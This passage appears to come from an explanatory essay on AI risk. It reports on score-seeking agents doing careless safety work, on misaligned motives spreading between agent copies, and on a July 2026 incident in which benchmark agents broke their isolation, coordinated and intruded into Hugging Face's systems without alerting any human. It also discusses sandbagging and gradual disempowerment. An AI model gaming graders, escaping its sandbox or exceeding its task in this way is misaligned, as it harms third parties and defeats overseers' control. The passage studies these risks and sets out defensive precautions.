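Such an agent works hard on whatever it expects someone to check. Research that makes AI more capable is relatively easy to check, because a researcher can run an experiment and see whether scores improve. Safety research is harder to check, because if a new test for hidden misalignment finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be poor. These agents could therefore speed up AI development much more than they speed up the safety work that has to keep pace with it. Redwood Research compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front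 with little behind it, because developers would have false confidence in their safety plans.

In the resource equation, careless safety work would lower ρ. If ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the agents' long-run share would rise from 2.4% to 36%, even though their everyday conduct had not worsened.

Redwood Research accepts that agents' carelessness might help if it also slowed down AI development and if most safety comes from people using the extra time to do safety work themselves. It also points out that agents may do poor safety research because training gave them too little feedback to learn how to do it well, not only because they are careless.

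The most direct remedy is better grading of safety research, especially late in training. Agents that chase scores should adapt quickly to a new standard, since they mostly need to learn what earns credit. Developers might only need to describe the grading honestly, if they have been truthful about it before. Correcting agents on their daily work is riskier because it may remove only the carelessness that developers notice.

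### Motives that change or spread

Fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several respects, according to Redwood Research. Most of them want something that is easy to provide, such as a high score. Copies of the same model don't share a goal. Each wants a high score for its own task, so it would report another copy if that earned it credit. Fitness-seekers also tend to reveal their misalignment early, since an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to wait for a better chance to misbehave. An agent that wants to stay in use is more dangerous, because it has reason to hide its own misconduct and that of other copies.

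These protections may not last, because agents' motives can change while they work. An agent could acquire an ambitious goal by chance, from an unusually ambitious task, or by hiding a fault and then having to hide the cover-up. An agent that seeks reward might realise that nobody is scoring its current work and have to decide what to pursue instead. An agent whose motives have changed could then influence others through shared memory files, messages or code. Ambitious goals are more likely to spread this way, because an agent with a long-term goal gains from recruiting others, while one seeking a high score today usually doesn't.

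The initial change can be very rare and still matter. If it happens once in every million tasks, the firm in the worked estimate, with 250,000 tasks a year, would have a 22% chance of at least one case a year. The outcome depends on how many other agents each affected agent wins over before someone stops it. If the average is 0.5, each case leads on average to two affected agents, including the first, and if it is 0.9, to ten. If it is above 1, the number can keep growing.

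Agents that are easy to satisfy are also easy to bribe, so an outsider or one ambitious agent could recruit many of them by promising a high score in return for their help. Redwood Research expects even unambitious agents to be a serious danger once they are much more capable, because taking control may be the most reliable way to secure the score they want.

Redwood Research describes this analysis as speculative, but many of its suggested precautions are practical. Developers could keep messages between agents readable, prevent agents from starting unmonitored copies, split ambitious goals into small tasks and audit agents throughout their use. They could also test for spread directly by having people act as a misaligned AI, control a small fraction of the agents' actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere.

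### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence of how score-seeking agents behave in large numbers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

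OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which agents break into test programs using one specified weakness. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

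The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
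| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's request, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents already knew how to produce the answers that the benchmark required, but they held back because they believed the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They broke into another company's systems to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI wasn't using a program that did this, so the agents could have had full marks just by submitting the answers.

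The damage was serious and the agents went far beyond their task, so this misalignment was not mild. But their main motive was to get a good score, as in the coding experiments. The incident is evidence that an ordinary wish to pass a test can lead to severe misconduct when the task is impossible and agents work alongside enough others for long enough. The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details also shows that agents may gather resources without wanting power for its own sake.

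The agents were less selfish than Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to be. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked their own success to run experiments for the group. Several of the agents that took this risk thought the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain their behavior.

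Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The conditions for low-stakes alignment failed here in several ways. OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. It investigated, and on 6 July switched to a fresh system, which erased the messages agents had left for one another. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds joined within hours, which left no time for retraining.

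People could still stop the agents, so in that sense they did not lose control. Many of the agents on the message board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, but the intrusion into OpenAI's systems lasted longer. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

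The investigation also shows how oversight comes to depend on AI. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. It wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out deception by a model that had taken part in the attack. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. But no team of people could have read the records in the six days they had.

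### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing.

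Models' limited ability is a weak reason to expect losses to stay bounded, because developers are working to make models more capable. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, the point at which careless safety work would start to matter most.

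Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms slightly on many tasks. It concludes that the company could probably limit any catastrophic harm from this. Whether underperformance is deliberate or careless may matter less than it seems, because both could leave safety research in the same poor state.

### Gradual disempowerment

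People could also lose control even if every agent does what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately as voters and consumers, but also simply because their work is needed. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason becomes weaker if the government can collect as much tax from AI companies.

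Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that leaves decisions to AI, and people have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over. The effects reinforce one another because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. The process does not require AI systems to seek power or coordinate.

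Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people direct falls from 95% to 20%. People would direct about twice as many resources as before, but most of the economy would no longer respond to what they want. This resembles Christiano's concern that ordinary rents build up into influence. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford basic necessities.

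Agency cost is a poor guide to this danger. In the resource equation, λ would have to include everything that people hand over willingly, and each transfer might benefit the person making it. Lower agency costs could even speed up these transfers by making delegation more attractive. Mild misalignment would also make the danger worse, because owners who can't follow their agents' work can't tell how much of it still serves them.

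*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while the social systems around it erode. The objection has some force, since AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, all of which need a working society. A serious breakdown might halt AI development before people permanently lost control. The objection is less convincing against relative disempowerment, where the economy keeps growing and nothing visibly breaks.

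Another difficulty is that if AI agents obey their owners, displaced workers lose power to the owners, who can still switch the agents off. That would be a serious political problem, but not a loss of control over AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may lose control too, because AI systems will do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to oversee closely.

People might also notice what was happening and stop it. A law requiring human oversight of certain decisions would remove the disadvantage for firms that already provide it, at least within one country. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would pass and keep such laws, because the companies with the most to gain from replacing people would also have the most money to oppose the laws.
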